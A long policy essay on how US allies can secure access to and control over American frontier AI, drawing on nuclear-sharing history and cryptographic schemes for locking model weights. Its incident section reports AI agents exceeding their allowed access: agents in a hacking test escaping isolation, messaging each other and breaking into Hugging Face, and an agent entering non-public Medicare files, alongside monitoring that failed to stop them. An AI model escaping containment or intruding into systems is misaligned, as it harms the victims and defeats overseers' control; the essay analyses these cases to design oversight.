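An ally might have more influence as a customer than through a committee seat that only guarantees it a hearing, because a company loses money when a customer leaves. The events of May partly support this. When Anthropic refused the EU, its main competitor stepped in, and by September ENISA had models from both companies. Allies in the Nuclear Planning Group cannot turn to another nuclear power for better terms, unless one counts Britain and France.

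Competition among American AI companies protects allied governments from the companies but not from Washington. All the leading American developers answer to the same government, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June simply because Washington asked. Leicht recommends avoiding dependence on any single vendor to guard against high prices and worsening service, and that works. An ally worried about Washington would need a supplier outside the United States, such as Mistral, whose models Leicht considers useful as a fallback but not equal to the best.

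Diplomacy also seems to have mattered at least as much as purchasing power. The three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after a meeting between governments, while German banks, which are also attractive customers, were still waiting.

The opposite worry is that allies who depend on the service will not criticise those who can withdraw it. NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July looks like an example. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official agenda to barely mention access to American models, although Washington decided who got them and European governments were frustrated. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* described European fears of losing access if Washington's political priorities changed.

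The quiet at the Ankara summit may have had other causes. Fable 5 had become available again a week earlier, which removed the most urgent grievance. The allies also had other disputes to deal with, and according to Chatham House, American threats over Greenland earlier in the year had already made Europeans wary of Washington.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, publicly objected three days after the June order. "Europe is an economic opportunity, not a security risk," she wrote in a post that News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) quoted in German. Later that month she told Bloomberg that she had raised the ban with the Trump administration and with Anthropic, and that Europe should rely less on single companies. But the EU was not yet very dependent on American models, and a government whose tax offices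 and power grids ran on one might be more careful about objecting.

Virkkunen's complaint was about access, as were Nagel's and Germany's repeated requests for Mythos. None of them asked for a say in how the United States uses the same models, though American use is the subject of nuclear consultation. Stanciuc reports that American agencies, including the National Security Agency, have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. An ally might want to know whether those agencies report the flaws they find in European software or keep them for spying, but a purchase contract gives it no standing to ask. NATO's Communications and Information Agency could negotiate a discount on tokens, but as a technical body it would have no authority to take up American espionage.

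### Leicht and Brookings on bargaining

Leicht starts from the premise that middle powers need the best available models because economic competitors and attackers will use the strongest systems they can get. No single middle power, in his view, can afford the investment needed to catch up. He therefore wants allies to import AI, but not the way companies and individuals mostly buy it, which is by subscription or through an API, a connection over which the customer's software sends requests to the model. Under those arrangements, the supplier can change the price, the terms or the model, and the customer usually has few enforceable rights.

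His alternative is "compute for access". An ally would help provide data centres, and in return the developer would sign a long-term agreement, backed by governments, that guaranteed models for the public sector and set the terms for private buyers. He sees OpenAI's Stargate projects abroad as a beginning, but most are too small to supply a whole economy. Britain's technology agreement with the United States was a step in the right direction but then stalled.

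Data centres on an ally's territory would make it a host, as some allies are for American nuclear weapons. A data centre takes years to build and nobody can move it in a crisis, so a developer that relied on computing power in Norway or Britain would have a strong reason to oppose an order that endangered the arrangement. But the developer could still use those data centres to serve customers elsewhere, so the ally would need a written guarantee of access.

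Leicht thought a complete cut-off unlikely because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and the exporting companies' business for a long time. The June interruption was milder, with two models unavailable for less than three weeks. So far the damage to American suppliers looks small. The EU complained and then negotiated for Mythos 5, and NATO was running billions of tokens through OpenAI's models by November. Washington may have learned that it can interrupt supply briefly without losing customers. The longer-term effect could be larger if European governments act on Virkkunen's advice, but a European alternative will take years.

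Brookings agrees with Leicht that middle powers cannot match American AI and should not try to do without it. It wants them to be able to move their work between suppliers, pool their public purchasing, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Leicht also urges allies to use their positions in the supply chain aggressively and to negotiate jointly. Brookings advises against this, and expects that even a cautious joint project could bring American threats over chip licences or security relationships.

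In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that supports Brookings' caution. The letter was addressed to countries that had endorsed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, countries that sign Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter, and its likely target was a Chinese organisation, but officials could apply the same wording to an allied buyers' group.

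Leicht's advice on joint negotiation survives this objection better than his advice on supply-chain pressure. A threat to stop selling lithography machines is too drastic for a dispute over one model, and Washington would probably not believe it. A joint purchase by thirty governments that all want the same terms is an ordinary commercial act, and it would give each government more bargaining power than it has alone.

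### What a contract could secure

A contract can set a deadline, a procedure and a penalty for breach, all of which the Athens promise lacks. It also binds the company that runs the service, which a promise from the US government would not.

The published terms of the two programmes mostly bind the customer. Glasswing members must meet Anthropic's security requirements and use Mythos defensively. Anthropic later allowed them to share their findings with outsiders, including regulators, so a government without access can at least learn about flaws from a member company. Daybreak is for vetted users doing authorised work. OpenAI also said publicly that it was committed to NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, but the statement is not enforceable. Neither company has announced a notice period, a guarantee of continued service or a right for allied governments to audit it. The contracts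 may contain such terms, but suppliers rarely publish their agreements with security agencies.

An ally with some bargaining power could reasonably ask for ninety days' notice before the company retires a model, raises the price or ends the ally's membership. It could require the company to keep an older model running if it has to withdraw the newest, as Anthropic did in June. It could ask for new versions on the day American customers get them, so that ENISA would not wait three months for a model that was already out of date. It could also ask for the right to audit what the company stores from the ally's requests, who can read it and whether the American government has asked for it. These audits would not cover the company's dealings with other customers, so they would reveal nothing about American use.

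These terms protect the ally against the company's decisions but much less against the US government's. A clause promising ninety days' notice would not have kept Anthropic's two models running in June. A contract cannot exempt a supplier from criminal penalties, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a party that stops performing because the law requires it. Even if the ally could claim damages, they would not protect its networks in the meantime.

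A contract could still limit the damage from an American order. Because the June letter left room for licences, a contract could require the company to apply for one immediately on the ally's behalf and, unless the law forbids it, to tell the ally about the order. Allies could also ask the Commerce Department for a standing licence covering NATO's agencies and named national agencies before any dispute arises. Officials could revoke it, but they would have to decide to cut off NATO specifically, rather than do so as a side effect of a letter about foreigners in general.

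## Three AI incidents of 2026 in which no leader was asked first

Contracts, licences and promises to consult all assume that somebody knowingly makes a decision. Three incidents in 2026 did not fit this assumption. In the spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst wrongly stated, in a report written with a chatbot's help, that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody asked a government before either intrusion, and there is no sign that anyone asked an ally about the ship.

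### Hugging Face, May to July

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and it relied on keeping the agents away from the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence:

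- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop.
- 5 July: a second alert followed after the agents' activity had put an internal service out of action. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
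- 8 July: agents reached the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: a third alert led OpenAI to investigate further.
- 20 July: OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.
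- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to understand what had happened, then told Hugging Face that same day. Hugging Face found the intruders itself and ended the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It also went to law enforcement, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it did not know who was responsible. On 17 July the two companies were in touch about the attack, but neither knew that OpenAI had caused it.

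OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. According to their figures, as given in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the evidence for the warnings of May and June, which matter most for judging who could have stopped the test, is OpenAI's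 own account. That account is unflattering enough to be believable, since OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating with one another.

### The Medicare portal, June to September

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

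OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. It had known about the intrusion for about four of those weeks without telling Australia.

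The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia noticed it after about 36 hours, in a daily check of the inbox. Its technical staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The minister's advisers heard about it on 17 September. Two days later one of her staff asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, because "we will get asked when they were advised", and nobody had. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, as Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported.

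At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and he agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when members asked why OpenAI had not called ministers, he said its staff had seen a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Waiting for more facts and contacting technical staff make sense for a researcher who has found a flaw in someone else's software. OpenAI reported this flaw through the same channel as ordinary flaws, even though its own agent had used it to enter a foreign government's system.

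The American government played little part in any of this. The Australian timeline up to 19 September contains no contact with Washington, although Australia is an American ally. A promise from Washington to consult Canberra first would not have helped here, because the American government had not done anything and quite possibly knew nothing.

### The Chinese ship, spring

CNN first reported on the ship on 18 September, months after the event, citing four anonymous people familiar with it. *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, places the episode during the American war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mixture of secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's cargo list. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst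 then used AI again to turn this into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

The forces were preparing to intercept the ship in the Middle East, with some service members getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false", and another said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Defense Department told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and was committed to rigorous checking. It neither confirmed nor denied the story, which still depends on the four sources.

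It is not publicly clear who ordered the preparations or how far up the chain of command the report went. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter in which two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the episode and asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November.

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts the muted reaction to this story with the alarm over rogue agents, and stresses that people were supervising the chatbot throughout. Biddle is right that the episode deserved more attention, but his suggestion that it could have led to human extinction goes too far, since China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of nuclear war. Human supervision was both a weakness and a safeguard here, because people believed the report but also found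 the mistake.

### Choices that nobody saw as important

Someone at OpenAI or in the American military made choices before each incident, but only one of those choices looked like something an ally might have a view on.

| Choice | How it probably looked at the time | What a rule agreed with allies could have required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests models for hacking ability with some safeguards off | Routine measurement | No connection to outside systems; independent inspection of the test site |
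| On-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June | A technical problem inside the company | A stop until a senior person has reviewed the alert |
| OpenAI resumes tests on 7 July | A return to normal after repairs | An outside check before restarting |
| OpenAI has an agent research medical spending | One run among billions | Automatic monitoring, with a stop when the agent enters a non-public system |
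| OpenAI waits before writing to Canberra | Prudence about the facts | Notice to a named government office within a fixed time |
| An analyst asks a chatbot about a cargo | Ordinary desk work | A person checks the answer against the original evidence |
| Commanders prepare to board a Chinese ship | A military operation with political risks | Prior consultation with the allies most exposed to a Chinese response |

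NATO's kind of consultation fits only the incident in the last row. Boarding a nuclear power's ship is rare and easy to recognise, and the American government commands the people who would do it. Even so, consulting allies might not have helped. If the Americans had shown them only the finished report, they would have debated what to do about a cargo that did not exist. To catch the error, they would have needed the manifest and the intercepts, just as Diefenbaker needed the photographs of the Cuban sites that Merchant brought him. American agencies guard intercepts closely, so an ally would probably have received less than that.

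The other rows concern technical or clerical matters that no foreign ministry would want to discuss one by one. An ally could take part only by helping to write the general rules and having some way to know whether companies and armed forces follow them.

### Speed

The speed of AI does not explain all three incidents. If allied governments could confer instantly, they could have discussed the boarding of the ship, provided the Americans had asked them. They would still have had no part in the two intrusions, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to ask about. Real governments are slower, but if OpenAI's staff had recognised in late June what the agents were doing, there would have been about two weeks to consult them before the attack on Hugging Face, which is longer than Kennedy took to choose a blockade.

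Only the Medicare intrusion happened too fast for a leader to be consulted. The agent entered the portal between about four and five in the morning, Australian time, and no minister could have advised on it even if OpenAI had been watching. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, and the victim had time to stop it. CNN's sources, at least in others' retellings, did not say how much time passed between the analyst's report and the aircraft taking off, although one complained that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

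Speed and quantity did make the agents harder to watch. If 1,200 agents exchange 70,000 messages in a week, that is about 10,000 a day, too many for the staff on call to read. OpenAI had an automatic review system in its products but did not apply it to these tests. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off when they use the internet in ways they should not. Such an alarm can be as fast as the agent, but the company still needs a rule for what to do when it goes off. NORAD dealt with a similar problem through pre-delegation. Giving a duty officer standing orders to stop a test is much easier to justify, because a mistaken stop wastes some of a company's time and money, while a mistaken launch could kill people.

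In a company with billions of runs, even a tiny share of mistaken stops would still interrupt work constantly, and staff would soon want to raise the threshold for stopping a run. Allied governments could usefully agree on that threshold, because OpenAI's staff had good reason to set it high.

### What limits agreed beforehand could have done

States already set limits in advance for situations where they expect no time to talk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends confidence-building measures like those the Cold War powers used to avoid accidental war, and suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" for AI. It also cites the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI.

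A limit only on breaking into other people's systems would have added nothing in July. OpenAI had already tried to enforce that limit by isolating the agents, and they got around the isolation. A limit on the test itself might have worked. After 20 July OpenAI cut off outbound network access, at first for all work in that research environment, and in its first public notice OpenAI (2026) conceded that its new controls slowed research. The company could have accepted the same slowdown in June. Without any outside connection, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face, although the discovery of several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defences makes this less certain.

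The Medicare case is harder to cover with advance guidelines. An agent needs the web to research medical spending, so a rule against connecting it would forbid the task and much of what customers buy agents for. The task began as ordinary work, and nobody could have listed it beforehand as a dangerous use. The only limits that fit are general ones that always apply, such as a monitor that stops an agent when it enters a system it has no permission to use, and these work only if the monitor detects the problem. Advance guidelines therefore work better for tests that are dangerous by design than for harmless tasks that go wrong.

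Pre-release testing would not have helped much either. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a foreign government tester would have had no occasion to see it.

In the ship incident, the limit would apply to the use of an AI-assisted report. The understanding between Biden and Xi would not have applied, since no machine came near a decision on nuclear weapons. An earlier safeguard was missing, and sources told CNN that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single set of standards for checking what AI tools produce. A rule that nobody may launch an operation based on such a report until a person has gone back to the evidence would have brought the check that stopped the boarding forward by a few hours. The United States could adopt that rule for its own forces immediately and promise allies to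 keep it. But some of the officials who spoke to CNN said analysts are under pressure to produce reports faster, and a person who checks in a hurry may simply approve the machine's answer.

### Notification as a form of consultation

An ally notified of an incident has no say in the act but can still influence the decisions that follow, including whether to shut a system down, what to tell the public, and whether to let the developer restart.

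The most practical use of notice is to let the affected organization fix the weakness. The Medicare portal stayed online until 15 September with a weakness that any hostile hacker could have found. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, Services Australia could have taken the portal down about a month earlier. Notice might also have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's later investigation found that in May, agents doing unrelated work had used Hugging Face users' accounts without permission. A warning then would have put Hugging Face on guard, but OpenAI did not piece this together until after the attack.

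A duty to report incidents achieves little unless developers must also search for them, and searching is expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on having its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. That would come to more than $180 million over a year, which smaller developers could not match. As a result of the search, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case like the Australian ones.

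Notifying others quickly can also lead to mistakes, but Hugging Face's conduct shows that these are tolerable. Its notice of 16 July gave limited findings and said that it was still assessing the effects. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company added a detailed timeline on 27 July, later corrected how long the attack had lasted, and on 30 July withdrew a mistaken attribution to an outside group. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes Kwon drawing the same lesson for OpenAI, that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". A wrong first attribution could do more damage between governments than between companies, so a first notice should give only the system affected and the time, and leave attribution for later. Similarly, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*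 reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner. An ally would want the investigators, not the company, to choose which dates the investigation covers.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act. An email to a public inbox, which a technical team rated as low in impact, did not usefully inform the Australian government. Allied governments could each name an office staffed day and night, and companies could agree to notify it. Governments and companies would also have to agree on who announces an incident first. By 18 September, ministerial staff in Canberra had read OpenAI's promise to publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve, and they worried that it would announce the Medicare breach before they did. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing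 without mutual agreement. That is understandable, but a government with a veto over publication might use it to avoid embarrassment while other countries remained exposed to the same agents.

OpenAI has improved its practice since. In the week before the hearing, it told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. But the New South Wales hack still happened, three months after Hugging Face, when OpenAI was already looking hard for such behaviour. Prompt notice let the people affected learn of the hack sooner, which is all it can be expected to do for a first intrusion. A second intrusion is different, because OpenAI stopped all use of the prototype on 25 July and reviews each type of work before restarting it. Restarting is a decision with a date and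 a responsible person, and an affected government could reasonably ask to be heard before it is made.

Reporting rules would not cover the incident with the Chinese ship unless armed forces had to report too. OpenAI reported because it feared for its reputation and faced parliaments, customers and possibly courts. The Defense Department can call the whole episode secret, and it would be reluctant to tell allies that it had nearly boarded a ship by mistake. Allies who share intelligence with the United States have a strong interest in hearing about such errors, because the same false report might reach their own commanders. They would be more likely to get an answer if they asked about general practice, such as how American forces check an AI-assisted warning before acting on it. The Nuclear Planning Group could ask the Americans this.

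## Two-key missiles in Britain and AI weights that can be copied

Prior consultation and incident notification work only if an American official or company decides to contact the ally. A second key removes that choice, because nobody can act without the ally's consent. Britain held such a key to 60 American Thor missiles based in eastern England between 1959 and 1963. Each missile could reach the Soviet Union and carried a 1.44-megaton warhead, about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Some writers on AI now propose that allies hold part of a key to the weights of a powerful American model, but weights, unlike missiles, can be copied overnight.

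### Who turned which key

Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the Thors, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. In February 1958 the two governments agreed to decide jointly on any launch. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the procedure on the bases. The American Strategic Air Command and the British Air Ministry sent orders at the same time through separate chains. In a countdown of about 15 minutes, the crew checked the targeting data, raised the missile and loaded the fuel. Then a British and an American officer each turned a key. The British key launched the missile and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike.

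The negotiators settled on two keys only a few weeks before they signed. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government for knowing too little about what American nuclear forces did in Britain and having too little control over it. The government had asked for a clause on missiles at American bases "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The two keys were still partly for appearances. According to Time magazine, newspaper pictures apparently meant to reassure showed an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, and the switch they fitted, marked "War" and "Peace".

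### Weak locks

The locks were poor. In 1960 a British launch officer leaned on the slot for the American key and accidentally armed a Thor missile. The manufacturer and the US Air Force fixed the fault in every missile, and both governments played down the incident. The British later learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles at once. Another launch officer remembered looking for ways round the two keys as "a game we all played", apparently to find the faults.

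The British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in a launch, on a base full of British servicemen, so Twigge and Scott find it virtually inconceivable that he could have overridden a British refusal. They do not rule out a British crew arming a missile without him. Each government relied on the people around the missile at least as much as on the lock.

The Americans also gave up some custody for speed. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, but bringing them from the American base at Lakenheath and making the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 officials decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which could then launch in 15 minutes. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, had received a warning that if another country operated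 the missile with the warhead already attached, American control amounted to holding one of the firing keys, and Britain could claim "exclusive custody" on the same grounds.

The British key also did not always give British ministers a say. During the Cuban missile crisis, the head of RAF Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, had authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. He later recalled that he repeatedly tried to reach the Air Ministry, got no answer, and acted on his own initiative. His senior staff officer, however, remembered continuous contact with London. If Cross was right, British officers controlled the second key for some days and the government did not.

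The key also covered only those 60 missiles, and the United States did not need British consent to raise its own bombers to DEFCON 2 in the same crisis.

### Coded locks on the weapon

In June 1962, while the Thors were still in service, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered weapons assigned to American and allied forces under NATO commands, at a cost of about $23 million. These locks became known as permissive action links. Most were electromechanical switches inside the weapon that worked only after someone entered a preset number. Bombs that technicians could not easily convert got a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

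Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had listed four possible purposes for the locks, each harder to achieve than the last:

- to stop a single deranged person;
- to meet the legal and political requirement of American control;
- to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle;
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

He thought the available locks would work well against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised troops. But someone who captured a weapon would have time to work on it, and could be stopped only if the weapon destroyed itself when they tried to bypass the lock.

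Later locks came closer to this. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) found that the newer ones permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. He had only unclassified sources and says he does not know exactly how the locks work, but he infers two principles from the published engineering. The lock blocks a step that every detonation requires, and the code is not stored inside it, so taking the lock apart does not reveal how to arm the weapon.

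The locks spread slowly. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974, and in 1981 half of the locks were mechanical combination types. Their security also depended on the people who set them. Bellovin reports that missiles in the United States had a launch code of eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable a missile.

According to Bellovin, permissive action links were originally meant to prevent allies from using American nuclear weapons. The United States kept the codes, so the links stopped an ally from using the weapons alone and gave it no veto over American use. The British key did give Britain a veto over American use of the Thor missiles, which never had these links. For the links to work as a second key, an ally would need to hold part of the code.

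Some early combination locks divided a five-number code between two people. Both knew the middle number, and each knew a different two of the other four. The division was weak because each person had only two numbers left to guess.

### Splitting a secret so that two of three can rebuild it

If a developer encrypted a model's weights, only someone with the key, a long secret number, could read them. Governments could split the key using threshold secret sharing, a method that the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It can divide a key among three holders so that any two can rebuild it, while one alone learns nothing about it.

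A small example uses arithmetic modulo 13, in which only the remainder after division by 13 counts, much as a clock counts hours modulo 12. Let the secret be 7. The person who divides it picks another number at random, here 5, and writes the rule f(x) = 7 + 5x. Each holder gets one value of the rule:

- Washington gets f(1) = 7 + 5 = 12.
- London gets f(2) = 7 + 10 = 17, which leaves 4.
- Berlin gets f(3) = 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves 9.

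The rule describes a straight line, and the secret is its value at zero. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the secret. Washington and Berlin hold the points at 1 and 3, so f(0) = (3 × f(1) − f(3)) ÷ 2. Modulo 13, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 7, because 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 1. Washington's share is therefore multiplied by 3 × 7 = 21, which is 8 modulo 13, and Berlin's by −7, which is 6 modulo 13. They compute 12 × 8 + 9 × 6 = 150. Since 11 × 13 = 143, the remainder is 7, which is the secret.

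London can't work out the secret from its number, 4, alone. If the secret were 0, the rule 0 + 2x would give London a 4. If it were 1, the rule 1 + 8x would do the same, and there is such a rule for every other possible secret up to 12. A real key has around 10<sup>77</sup> possible values instead of 13, so guessing is hopeless.

The governments would still have to bargain over who can outvote whom. If any two of three shares could unlock an American model, London and Berlin could do so against Washington's wishes, which Washington would never accept, and Washington could ignore one ally's objection by turning to the other. If all three shares were needed, each government would have a veto, but an enemy could lock the model for good by destroying one share. American officials made much the same objection to an allied veto in the 1960s. A layered scheme avoids both problems. The developer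 splits the key into two parts, both necessary, gives one to Washington, and divides the other among five allies so that any two can rebuild it. Unlocking the model would then require Washington and at least two allies.

Whoever combines the shares has the whole key from then on. More recent methods avoid this. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites jointly create an encryption key, and each keeps its own secret part. Every site must do part of the decryption to read a result, and nobody ever holds the complete secret. This requires all three sites to agree, whereas Shamir's method can be set up to need only two of three holders.

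Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by William MacAskill, proposes this kind of shared control, with each founding country holding part of the encrypted weights.

### After the weights are unlocked

Secret sharing controls who can unlock the file, but to run the model in the ordinary way, the chips need the weights in readable form. Once the weights are unlocked, the operator can answer a million requests or copy the file to another building without asking the allies again. The allies could insist that the company re-encrypt the file every night, but they would have to trust that nobody had kept a readable copy.

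Thor did not have this problem, because each missile had its own lock, each launch needed the key, and firing one missile did not unlock the other 59. The warheads that officials left attached in 1960 to allow a faster launch are a closer parallel, because keeping the weapons always ready weakened custody, and a model in continuous use is also always ready.

The developer also trains the model, so the developer has readable weights before anyone can lock them. A requirement for allied consent would have to start during training, with every saved version encrypted as it was produced. A company could easily break such a rule without anyone noticing. A bomb designer can block the one step that every detonation requires, but running a model is ordinary arithmetic that any sufficiently large set of suitable chips can do.

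Researchers have tried to build the lock into the model itself, which is the nearest software equivalent of a permissive action link. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes models that need an access key to work, so a stolen copy would be of little use without one. Earlier locks broke when the owner trained the model a little further, because even modest changes to the weights could overwrite them. The 2025 method is meant to survive such updates. It protects the owner from thieves and dishonest customers, but it would not protect an ally from the owner, who trained the model and could make an unlocked version.

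Homomorphic encryption would go further. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without being able to read them, and the result is also encrypted. In the trial with three sites, every coefficient of a medical statistics model matched the unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Applied to a language model, the method could in principle require the allies' consent for every answer. But a frontier model is vastly larger than the model in that trial, and computing on encrypted numbers is far slower than ordinary computing. The allies also could not consider each answer individually, so a machine would have to approve answers under rules that governments had agreed beforehand. Those rules would serve as advance guidelines and, unlike the Athens guidelines, would be enforced by a technical lock.

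### Chips that report what they are running

A more practical approach decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of a processor, which even the operator's own system software cannot read. The allies would send their shares of the key there only after checking what program the machine is running. They would do this by remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains for a humbler purpose. It works roughly as follows:

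1. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The ally sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number together, with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The ally checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program, and makes sure that the random number is its own, so that nobody can send it an old report.

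If the approved program never writes the weights to a disk and serves only agreed users, the allies keep some control after the weights are unlocked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how the same hardware lets several parties share information only for set purposes. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined that ran confidential safety evaluations.

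Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, though several weaknesses remain. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a small language model and close to zero for one with 70 billion weights.

Attestation shows that the machine started with the approved program, but it gives much less assurance about what happens if someone finds a flaw in that program an hour later. It also relies on the chip manufacturer to vouch for the keys, and the leading manufacturers, including NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, are American. An ally that wanted to check on the American government would be relying on certificates from companies under that government's authority.

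Scale is a further problem, at least on older chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers NVIDIA's version on the 2022 H100 chip the most relevant for AI, but notes that it could not cover work spread over several chips. A frontier model needs hundreds or thousands of chips for training and more than one to run. NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would remove the single-chip limit.

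Physical access is the most serious weakness. According to *Crypto x AI*, manufacturers have chosen low overhead over resistance to physical attack. Someone who can open the machine may be able to defeat its protection, so everyone has to trust whoever owns the building. Thor had the same weakness, and the British veto was the stronger one because the missiles stood on British bases.

Security specialists do not treat the problem as solved. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what mattered most. Protected computing of this kind ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold weights ranked eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, but their disclosed interests are more in testing, auditing and monitoring than in hardware.

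### A data centre on allied soil

An ally could insist that the model run in a building it controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, which means everyone would also know where the model can run. An ally could host those chips and guard them itself. Some recent designs described in *Crypto x AI* add evidence that a machine is registered and located in a particular secured data centre, so that a similar machine elsewhere cannot produce a valid report.

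The company would then have to worry that the host might open the machines and try to extract the weights. The obvious answer is joint guarding. American officers lived on RAF bases and kept the warheads, and American staff could do the same for the weights. The ally would control the building and its electricity, and the company would control the model, so each would depend on the other.

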